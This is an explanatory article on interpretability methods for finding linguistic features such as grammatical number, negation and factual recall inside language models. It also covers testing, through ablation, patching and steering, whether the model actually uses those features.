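# Finding gender agreement, negation and factual recall inside language models, and testing whether the model uses what is found

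## What it means for a language model to contain a linguistic feature

A language model is a neural network that scores every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Models trained only on this task write largely grammatical sentences. They put "are" after "the dogs" and "is" after "the dog", although no programmer gave them a rule of agreement. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of such networks, in part to find what inside a model corresponds to notions like plural, feminine or negated. They call a candidate a feature, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity that they take to represent one property of the text.

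### From tokens to a prediction

A grammatical continuation of the prompt "The dogs in the park" needs "are", even though the nearest noun, "park", is singular. Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the transformer's steps for Pythia-70M, a small open model from a family built for research.

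The model first splits the text into tokens. Common words are single tokens that include the preceding space, so "The dogs in the park" becomes "The", " dogs", " in", " the" and " park". Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. Tokenization ignores grammar, so " dog" and " dogs" are separate vocabulary entries, and the plural "-s" is not a separate token here. The model must therefore associate whatever it has learned about plurality with " dogs" as a whole.

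Each token then selects a vector from a learned table. In Pythia-70M that vector is a list of 512 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Five tokens give five streams. If r(ℓ) is the stream at one position after layer ℓ, then

r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) from its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Pythia-70M repeats this six times. Because the stream is a plain sum, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: what one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some layer subtracts it again.

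Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each. To compute its output at " park", the head takes the dot product of the query at " park" with the key at every position up to and including " park", and converts these products into weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at " park". The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head transfers. Since a head never uses positions to the right, information about "dogs" can reach " park" but not the other way round.

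The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the list back to the vector's original size. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Pythia-1B, a larger model in the same family, has 8,192 neurons in each layer, compared with 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the final position with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. Each dot product is a logit, the raw score of that token as the next one, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. We can measure agreement with the logit difference, here the logit of " are" minus that of " is". A positive value means that the model gives the plural verb a higher probability than the singular.

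So for the model to predict the right verb, information that "dogs" is plural has to reach the stream at " park" and raise the scores of plural verbs there. Solinsky and Pakhomov started from the hypothesis that a number feature sits on the noun, an attention head copies it to the last position, and the result overlaps with the output vectors of verbs with the matching number. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured a route of this kind in Pythia-1B for prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". It runs from neurons at the subject, through one main attention head, to neurons at the last position that influence the choice of verb form.

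### Neurons and superposition

A linguistic feature such as "plural" or "negated" may not have a neuron of its own. Some neurons have a clear role, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no evident connection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

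The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more than n features by giving each one a nearly perpendicular direction. A measurement along one direction then also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any given input.

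*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that tiny networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Each network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

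Whether a feature counts as recoverable depends on the decoder, as an even smaller example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) shows. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and the network stores only h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. A decoder that treats the two signs separately is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². For p = 1%, that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder recovers only half of it, however rare the features are.

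Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Two features at right angles to each other will each show up in both neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's prediction error is lower if the neuron is active for two of the features (about 0.7) than if it is active for only one (about 0.8), so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real language model.

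Neurons can also be useful units of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They found that about 200 MLP neurons account for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form on a standard set of agreement sentences. This explanation is about as compact as one that uses learned features. Neurons did much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the contraction step, where there is less reason for any one coordinate to mean anything.

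### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, a researcher needs some way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An activation vector here is any internal vector of the model, such as the residual stream at " dogs" after the third layer. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the SAE splits such a vector x as

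x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one, the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active on input x, and it is zero for most features. The constant vector b is an offset, and ε(x) is the error term. For " dogs" one might hope to see a handful of active features, perhaps one for plural nouns and one for animals. A person or another language model, not the SAE, names the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

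Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs for Pythia-70M 64 times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions, which comes to 32,768 features for 512 dimensions. With so many directions available, there are endlessly many ways to add up to x, and the training has to single out a useful one. It does so with two aims. The SAE should reproduce x faithfully, and it should do so with few active features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

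‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, everything on the right of the earlier equation except ε(x). The first part punishes inaccurate reconstruction. The second punishes total feature activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. (The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise evade the penalty, by making every fᵢ small and every vᵢ long.) Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features for each input, the method that Solinsky and Pakhomov chose.

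Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that these aims conflict. The person who trains the SAE chooses the balance by setting α. A high α gives short descriptions that lose information, while a low α gives accurate descriptions with so many active features that they are hard to interpret.

The error term, ε(x) = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. In the Pythia-70M SAEs it made up between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in the error. The language model computes with all of x, including the error. When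 Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, its performance on verb agreement fell severely. They therefore keep the error terms in their analysis as separate components.

Both training aims concern only x. The SAE receives no information about what the language model later does with x, so an SAE feature with a convincing label is only a candidate for a feature the model uses. Separately, there are wider doubts about whether SAEs recover a model's real units.

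### Gender agreement, negation and factual recall

In French, every noun is either masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives change form to match it, which is called gender agreement. For example, "la petite table" (the small table) uses feminine forms, while "le petit livre" (the small book) uses masculine ones. Learners have to memorise that the word "table" is feminine, since nothing about a table is female.

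English pronouns depend on the gender the reader takes a person to have, as "she" does in "Mary said that she was tired". This can differ from grammatical gender even within a single phrase, since "la victime" (the victim) takes feminine adjectives even when the victim is a man. An internal direction that separates "Mary" from "John" is therefore weak evidence of how a model represents noun classes. The best-known "gender direction" in the field also concerns people rather than noun classes. It comes from the finding that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

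Negation reverses or excludes what a phrase would otherwise assert. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "mammal" is a correct continuation and "frog" is a wrong one. Without the "not", "frog" would be correct and "mammal" would be wrong.

In factual recall, the model completes a statement about the world. The prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" gives a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (being located in a country), and the model has to supply the answer, "Italy". Since "Italy" isn't in the prompt, the link between the two must come from the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. In verb agreement, by contrast, the word "dogs" already shows that the subject is plural, and the model only has to use that information when it predicts the verb.

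Zhou and colleagues point out that negation also differs from factual recall in how words contribute to the answer. In factual recall, "Colosseum" and "country" each raise the score of "Italy" independently, and the model can reach the answer by adding their contributions. Negation doesn't work this way, because "not" can go with any concept and so favours no particular answer by itself, while "amphibian" by itself favours frogs. Finding a direction for "not" would leave the main question unanswered, which is how "not" and "amphibian" combine.

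### Readable and used

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell singular from plural subjects using only the residual stream at " park", and the probe succeeds every time. The subject's number can then be read from the model's activity, but the model might not use that information when it predicts "are".

A probe can find a feature in a network that was never trained to compute it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random, untrained one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of their input features readable. If "dog" and "plural" are inputs to such a network, a probe can find "dog and plural" in its activity. Trained models can also have readable grammatical features that don't affect agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb form, while altering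 others leaves it unchanged.

When a linear probe fails to find a property, the property may still be present, and the model may still use it. In the example with h = f₁ − f₂, a linear probe does poorly on information that a slightly more flexible decoder recovers almost perfectly. Later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

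Some philosophers define representation partly by use. Under Harding's "use criterion", a system represents a property only if it uses the information its activity carries about that property to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general, since one could conclude that a model represents number for the purpose of choosing verbs, but not that it represents number in general. Experiments usually test the narrower claim, which needs evidence other than a probe's accuracy. The researcher has to change the feature inside the running model, by removing it (ablation) or by substituting its value from another sentence (activation patching), and see whether the logit difference between " are" and " is" changes.

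## Finding candidate features with contrasting sentences

Researchers need a candidate feature before they can change it inside a running model. They usually find candidates by comparing the model's activity on sentences that have a property with its activity on sentences that lack it. The usefulness of this comparison depends first on the choice of sentences.

### Building the pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under study. "The author near the senators" needs "is", and "The authors near the senators" needs "are". Only the number of the subject changes, so any difference in the model's activity at " senators" must come from that change. The noun "senators" is a distractor, since it is closer to the verb than the subject is but the verb doesn't agree with it. It is the same in both sentences, so a feature for the number of the latest noun has the same value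 in both and won't show up as a difference.

This pair comes from *CausalGym* by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. Most of it reworks SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammar tests with fewer than 50 items per test, some deliberately ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical versions, divided them into slots such as subject, preposition and distractor, and combined the fillers freely. They removed by hand fillers that would have produced doubtful sentences. This gave them 400 examples per task for finding a direction and another 100 for evaluating it.

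The two sentences should also have the same number of tokens, because the comparison runs position by position. If the tokenizer split "authors" in two, every later word would move one place to the right. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore gave all sentences in a set the same length, which meant they could not look for mechanisms that sentences of different lengths share. CausalGym allows unequal lengths and compares the last token of each slot.

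The words need to vary from pair to pair, because SAE features often respond to particular tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "The" at the start of a sentence. If every pair contrasted "child" with "children", we couldn't tell a feature for the word "children" from a feature for plural nouns. Sentence structure needs to vary too. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that affects the verb only when other words separate the verb from its subject, so sentences like "The children play" would never reveal it. Marks and colleagues used four structures, including "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb agrees with "managers", and "The athlete that the managers like", where it agrees with "athlete".

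Clean pairs are harder to write for properties other than number. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked for edits that remove the property, keep the meaning and leave the sentence grammatical. For the linking verb "be", they paired "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse", but this edit also adds a word and replaces "was" with a verb that carries more meaning. For suffixes that form verbs, one of their pairs contrasts "stabilize the situation" with "stable the situation", which is ungrammatical and so breaks their own rule. A feature that is active on grammatical errors would separate that pair just as well as a feature for suffixes.

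Control pairs help catch such mistakes. One kind tests the candidate on constructions that resemble the target. Jing and colleagues found a past-tense feature that was active on all 80 of their past-tense sentences and on none of the sentences with the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". A harder control would have been "the walls are painted", which has the "-ed" ending but no past tense. Another kind tests the search method. The researcher keeps the sentences but gives them labels unrelated to the property, for instance by sorting the nouns into two groups at random. Nothing in the language corresponds to these groups, so if the method finds a "feature" for them, its other findings deserve less trust.

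### Choosing a measure of behaviour

Some search methods also need a number for what the model does. The usual choice is the logit difference. If z(a) and z(b) are the logits of two candidate tokens, the softmax function divides e^z(a) and e^z(b) by the same sum to get the probabilities p(a) and p(b). The sum cancels in the ratio, which leaves

z(a) − z(b) = ln( p(a) / p(b) ).

A logit difference of 2 between " are" and " is" means that " are" is about 7.4 times as probable as " is", whatever the probabilities of other words.

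Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the correct token scores higher than the wrong one. Researchers should measure it first, because a model that fails at a task has no working mechanism for it. On CausalGym, where guessing gives 50%, average accuracy rises from 62% for the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) to 89% for the one with 6.9 billion. Accuracy is too coarse for judging single features, because removing one might lower the logit difference from 3 to 0.5, a large effect, without changing accuracy. CausalGym therefore scores an intervention by its log odds-ratio, which is how far the logit difference moves from the original answer towards the other one. A move from 3 to −1 scores 4, and an intervention without effect scores 0.

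An intervention that makes both "is" and "are" a hundred times less probable does not change their logit difference, even though the model is now unlikely to produce either word. The combined probability of the two words is therefore worth recording alongside the difference.

A single verb pair is also a poor measure of grammatical number. "Is" and "are" introduce the present progressive ("are running"), while "has" and "have" introduce the perfect ("have left"). Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that a search with one such pair mixes features for number with features for these tenses, so they combined 367 verb pairs in their measure. This is practical only if each form is a single token. Pythia's vocabulary has "uphold" as one token but splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds", so that verb is unsuitable.

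### Probes and average differences

The simplest way to get a candidate direction is to record the residual stream at one layer and position for every sentence, then subtract the mean for the singular sentences from the mean for the plural ones. Another way is to train a linear probe on the same recordings. The probe computes a·x + b for each vector x and turns the result into a probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts a and b until the predictions fit the labels, and the researcher then uses the vector a as the direction.

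Probes take little compute, and they work for properties that have no obvious pair of next words to compare. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each combination of grammatical property and language, using annotated sentences in 23 languages and the middle layer of two models, Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. Before training, they added up the activity at all tokens of a sentence, which loses the information about which word carries the property. To select SAE features, they estimated how strongly each feature influenced the probe's output and kept the top 32. A small fraction of the features accounted for most of the influence. Because this ranking measures influence on the probe, a feature can rank first without affecting the words the model produces.

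A probe may score well because of its own training, not because the model represents the feature. Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large a flat boundary can separate 400 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. Perfect accuracy on 400 training sentences is therefore no evidence that the model represents number. New sentences are a better test, but only if they contain new nouns, because a probe that has memorised which nouns are plural can classify them correctly in any sentence. Training a probe on arbitrary labels shows how much it can memorise. If it does as well on random groups of nouns as on number, its accuracy on number means little.

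Arora and colleagues compared seven methods by swapping the value along each method's direction between the two sentences of a pair. For Pythia-1B, the average log odds-ratio was 3.66 for probes, 3.17 for the difference in means and 0.03 for a random direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to change the model's answer, reached 10.74. But DAS can also learn to produce arbitrary answers. A second score, selectivity, takes account of success with arbitrary labels. Probes scored 4.24 on selectivity, DAS 3.34 and the difference in means 3.09.

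The comparison also gives a reason to be wary of choosing directions by how well they separate the classes. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference in means for how activations vary within each class, which gives the best possible linear separation if both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Yet its log odds-ratio for Pythia-1B was only 0.29.

### SAE features that separate the two sets

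With a trained SAE, the researcher does not have to construct a direction, and can check which features in the dictionary are active on one set of sentences and not on the other. Bhalla and colleagues select features by the difference between their mean activations on the two sets, then train small probes on the best 1, 5, 10 or 20. A mean can mislead when a few sentences have very high activations. Solinsky and Pakhomov use Cliff's delta instead, which depends only on the order of the values. Take every combination of one plural and one singular sentence, and let p and s be the feature's activations on them. Then

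δ = (share of combinations with p > s) − (share with p < s).

It is 1 if every plural value is higher than every singular value, −1 if every plural value is lower than every singular value, and near 0 if the two sets overlap heavily.

Suppose a feature has the values 3, 4 and 5 on three plural sentences and 0, 0 and 4 on three singular ones. Comparing each plural sentence with each singular one gives nine pairs. The plural value is higher in seven, lower in one and equal in one, so delta is (7 − 1)/9, or about 0.67. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7, so this feature just misses their cutoff.

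The measure makes no assumption about the shape of the two distributions, but it doesn't measure the distance between them. A feature with values around 0.02 on plural sentences and 0.01 on singular ones can get the maximum score of 1. The measure also undervalues features that cover only part of a property. For example, a feature that is active only on plural nouns for people is never active on the singular sentences. But if 60% of the plural sentences have such a subject, its delta is 0.6 and the cutoff removes it. A researcher who expects a property to be spread over several features should use a lower cutoff, or compute delta separately for different groups of words.

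Once a feature passes, someone has to name it from the texts on which it is most active, and the name can be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the features active on the word "growing" in one passage. One feature's automatic label looked inaccurate when the author checked its strongest activations, which were on verbs that go with parts of the body. Even a careful reading of the most active texts leaves out the feature's weaker activations. A feature that is strongest on plural nouns may also be weakly active on many other words.

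Knowing what activates a feature doesn't establish what the feature does to the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny two-layer transformers on artificial languages, including a simple fragment of English. Their SAEs produced a feature that was active only on adjectives. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten different values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, while the model generated text, neither the share of adjectives nor the share of grammatical sentences changed visibly. The result shows that an SAE can produce such features, but not how common they are in real language models, which are far larger.

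### Reading a feature with the logit lens

The logit lens offers a quick look at what a feature might do to the output. It takes the model's last step, the dot product with each token's output vector, and applies it directly to an internal vector, here the direction v of an SAE feature:

scores = Norm(v) · U,

where U is the matrix of output vectors and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. If the highest scores belong to " are", " have" and " do", the feature probably promotes plural verbs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the same idea to the input side. They compare the weights that the SAE uses to detect the feature with the model's table of token vectors, which gives the input tokens most likely to activate it.

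The method needs no sentences, and its scores can identify tokens whose logits a feature affects. Liu and Deng selected features whose scores pointed clearly to one group of related tokens and removed them one at a time in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing such a feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a feature of matching size whose scores did not point clearly to one group.

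Many features have no clear reading, however. In the two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter passed the test. That share depends partly on the cutoffs, set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers held with other cutoffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had a clear output reading, while more than half did in the last layer. The early features were readable on the input side instead. An early feature for plural nouns may therefore produce a meaningless list of output words and still affect the verb, since later layers can transform its contribution.

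The test is also strict for grammatical features, because it requires the ten highest-scoring tokens to be spelled similarly, as "trust" and "distrust" are. "Are", "have" and "do" have little spelling in common, so a plural-verb feature could easily fail the test even though a linguist would recognise it immediately.

### Attribution patching

All of these methods can find a feature that differs between the sentences, but none of them measures its effect on the model's answer. Activation patching does. Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input. They run the model on the clean input, overwrite one component a with its value from the patch input, and record how much the measure m changes:

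effect of a = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input).

This takes a separate run for every component. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M contain about 590,000 features in total at each token position. Most are zero in both sentences and need no test, but testing the rest over thousands of sentences still takes many runs. Larger models have more layers and larger dictionaries.

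Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

estimated effect of a = (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_patch − a_clean).

The gradient is the rate at which m changes when a changes very slightly, measured on the clean input. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every component. This pass and one ordinary run on each sentence are enough to estimate all the effects.

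The following table shows four features with invented numbers. The measure m is again the logit difference between " are" and " is".

| Feature | Value on "The teacher" | Value on "The teachers" | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Feature A behaves like a plural feature, and its estimate is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. The true effect is somewhat smaller because the feature's influence levels off at high values. Feature B is active on the singular noun and favours "is", so removing it raises m. Feature C strongly influences the verb but has the same value in both sentences, so it can't distinguish them. The estimate misses feature D's effect. Suppose a later neuron adds 0.4 to m for every unit of D above 2, and nothing below that. At D's clean value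 of 0, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimate, but raising D to 5 adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. With ten evenly spaced points from 5 down to 0.5, six lie above 2, so the average gradient for feature D is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.24 × 5 = 1.2, which is correct. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most of Pythia-70M but too low in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients, which needs more compute as the number of points grows.

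*AtP* (2024) describes two other ways the estimate can miss important components. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes barely affect it, so its gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect it. A component can also have positive and negative effects through different paths that nearly cancel in the gradient but not in its actual effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that a gradient search missed noun features that changed the verb when patched in full.

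How can a researcher tell which estimates to distrust? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They write the error as

½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where δ is the change in activation and H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Dividing the size of the first term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. Near zero, the estimate is sound; near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. They propose to screen all components with attribution patching, flag those with high scores, and add the correction term only for these. On Llama-3.1-8B a version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

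They don't show how much extra error the SAE's own nonlinear step would add. The one-step correction would also miss a sharp threshold like the one for feature D, since the gradient isn't changing at zero either. So it is safer to rank features with attribution patching and then measure the top ones again with real patching. *AtP* recommends also patching random groups of the rejected components, which gives a statistical limit on the size of the missed effects.

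### One search for 145 properties

Most studies look for one property at a time. LinguaLens applied the same procedure to 99 properties of English and 46 of Chinese, ranging from word endings and passive sentences to metaphor and politeness. It studied Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE for each of the model's 32 layers. For each property, people wrote five sentence pairs, a language model expanded the set to 50, and volunteers edited and reviewed the result.

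The search first computes each feature's average change in activation between the two sentences of a pair, and keeps the quarter of features with the largest changes. It then counts a feature as on if its activation reaches a threshold and off otherwise, and calculates its sufficiency (S) and necessity (N). Sufficiency is the probability that the feature is on in the sentence with the property, given that it is off in the sentence without the property. Necessity is the probability that the feature is off in the sentence without the property, given that it is on in the sentence with the property. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2SN/(S + N), which is low if either is low.

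Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature is tested on 50 pairs. It is on only in the sentence with the property in 30 pairs, on in both sentences in 15, and off in both in 5. Sufficiency is 30/35, or 0.86, and necessity is 30/45, or 0.67, which gives a score of 0.75. Jing and colleagues report average scores for their selected features of 0.75 to 0.82 across the four levels of English they studied (morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics) and 0.64 to 0.86 for Chinese.

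Jing and colleagues define a feature's threshold as its median activation over the corpus, and count the feature as on at or above that value. But a sparse feature is zero on most inputs, so its median would be zero and it would always count as on. The median presumably covers a narrower set of values than the formula indicates, and anyone repeating the method would need to know which ones. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because the same 50 pairs were used to select the features and to score them. Swapping the labels within a random half of the pairs and repeating the search would show how high the best feature scores by chance.

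GPT-4o then judged which of the ten highest-scoring features for each property matched it. Three linguists checked 290 of these decisions and agreed with 279. This supports the labels, but sufficiency and necessity here measure only how a change in the text affects the feature, not how the feature affects the text that the model writes.

Jing and colleagues set selected features to 0 or to 10 while the model wrote, and had GPT-4o judge whether the corresponding property had become weaker or stronger. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features. Politeness gave the best result. Raising its features made the text more polite in 60% of trials, against 32% for random features, and removing them made it less polite in 44%, against 20%. For past tense, removal succeeded in 48% of trials, against 44% for random features, a difference of about two texts at 50 trials per feature.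 Raising a past-tense feature increased the number of past-tense forms, but one published sample is barely coherent.

The combined score for these interventions counts an effect in the wrong direction as support for the feature, at half its size, so a larger effect in the wrong direction raises the feature's score. This matters for similes, where removing the selected features weakened the property slightly less often than removing random ones (48% against 52%).

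Jing and colleagues suggest that removing a feature has little effect because other features carry the same property and compensate. They tested part of this idea on similes and politeness by changing up to four related features in one layer at once. This hardly increased the effect relative to changing random features.

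## Testing whether the model uses a feature

Jing and colleagues found features that closely track a grammatical property, but switching those features on or off often changed little in the text the model generated. Researchers can change a feature in a running model in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion about whether the model relies on it.

Suppose a researcher has found a feature that may represent "plural subject" at the noun in "The authors near the senators". Let m be the logit of " are" minus the logit of " is". With invented numbers, m is 3 after this phrase and −3 after "The author near the senators", so changing the subject in the text moves m by 6. The researcher then keeps the singular phrase but gives the feature the value it has in the plural one, and m rises from −3 to 1. This change of 4 is the feature's indirect effect, the part of the subject's influence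 that passes through the feature. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also uses the term for whole components such as attention heads. The indirect effects of several features need not add up to 6, because two features may carry the same information, and later layers may respond only when both change.

### Four claims about one feature

"The model uses the plural feature" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

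| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is necessary | Remove it from plural sentences (ablation) | m falls much further than after removing a random feature of similar size |
| The feature is sufficient when forced | Put it into singular sentences, with its value from a plural sentence (activation patching) or a chosen value (steering) | m rises and the text stays fluent |
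| The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | Record it on many new sentences without changing anything | It is on when a plural subject leads the model to favour "are", and off otherwise |
| The feature carries the effect of an earlier feature to a later one | Change the earlier feature while holding this one at its original value | The later feature, and the verb, now change much less |

One of these claims can be true of a feature when another is false. If two features carry the subject's number and either one alone can make the verb agree, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A feature that marks which noun is the subject might be necessary for agreement but could never make a verb plural by itself. Some plural features in Pythia-70M are active on plural nouns but have no effect on the verb. If forcing a feature on changes the verb but the feature is inactive in ordinary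 sentences, the researcher has found a way to control the model, which may have little to do with how the model normally produces verbs.

### Ablation

To remove an SAE feature, the researcher runs the model on "The authors near the senators" up to the SAE's layer, computes the feature's activation fᵢ(x), and subtracts its contribution from the residual stream:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ.

The other features and the SAE's error term stay unchanged. The remaining layers then run on x′, and the fall in m measures how much the model depended on the feature. For a unit vector a, taken from a probe or a difference in means, the equivalent edit is x′ = x − (x·a) a.

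Zero ablation sets a feature's activation to zero. It suits SAE features, which are already zero on most inputs. For neurons and ordinary directions, zero can have a meaning of its own. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) searched an LSTM, a type of network older than the transformer, for neurons, and values to set them to, that would switch a verb between singular and plural. One neuron needed a value of −1 for singular verbs and about 0.5 for plural ones. Setting that neuron to zero would move it two thirds of the way from its singular value to its plural value.

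Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of sentences. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used it on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". The average keeps what the prompts share, such as grammar, and erases what differs, such as the names. The effect depends on which sentences are averaged. If a feature is 4 on plural sentences and 0 on singular ones, its average over equal numbers of both is 2, so mean ablation only halves it on plural sentences.

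A large fall in m shows that the model needed the feature in these sentences, unless the change damaged the model more generally. The comparison with random features helps check for this. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the feature may be irrelevant or other features may carry the same information.

Makelov and colleagues also apply this reasoning to a whole dictionary. They test whether the features together are sufficient for the task by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and whether they are necessary by keeping only the average activation and the error term. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in the second test, the error term contains information that the features were supposed to capture.

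### Activation patching

Ablation may produce an activation that never occurs in the model's normal runs. Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the new value from a real run. If patching the plural feature's value into "The author near the senators" moves m towards 3, then a naturally occurring value of the feature is enough to change the verb. Patching the value from the singular sentence into the plural one tests whether the plural value is necessary.

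The sentence that supplies the value determines what the experiment measures. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt about Mary and John. If the other prompt replaces one of these names with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it chooses between the two people in the story. Similarly, patching from "The poets near the senators" into "The author near the senators" changes the noun as well as its number.

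Researchers often patch the whole residual stream at one position. If the patch changes the model's prediction as expected, it shows where the information is, but it can't identify a feature because it transfers everything at that position that differs between the two sentences. If the prediction doesn't change, the position may still have held the information at an earlier layer. For example, if an attention head has copied the subject's number from "authors" to "senators" by layer 5, patching "authors" after layer 10 won't change that copy.

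### Steering

In steering, the researcher chooses the value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common method called clamping. At every token they compute the SAE's features and error term, set one feature to a value α, rebuild the activation from the edited features, and add the error term back. The net result is

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ.

Other researchers add a fixed amount of the direction, x′ = x + αv, whatever the feature's current value.

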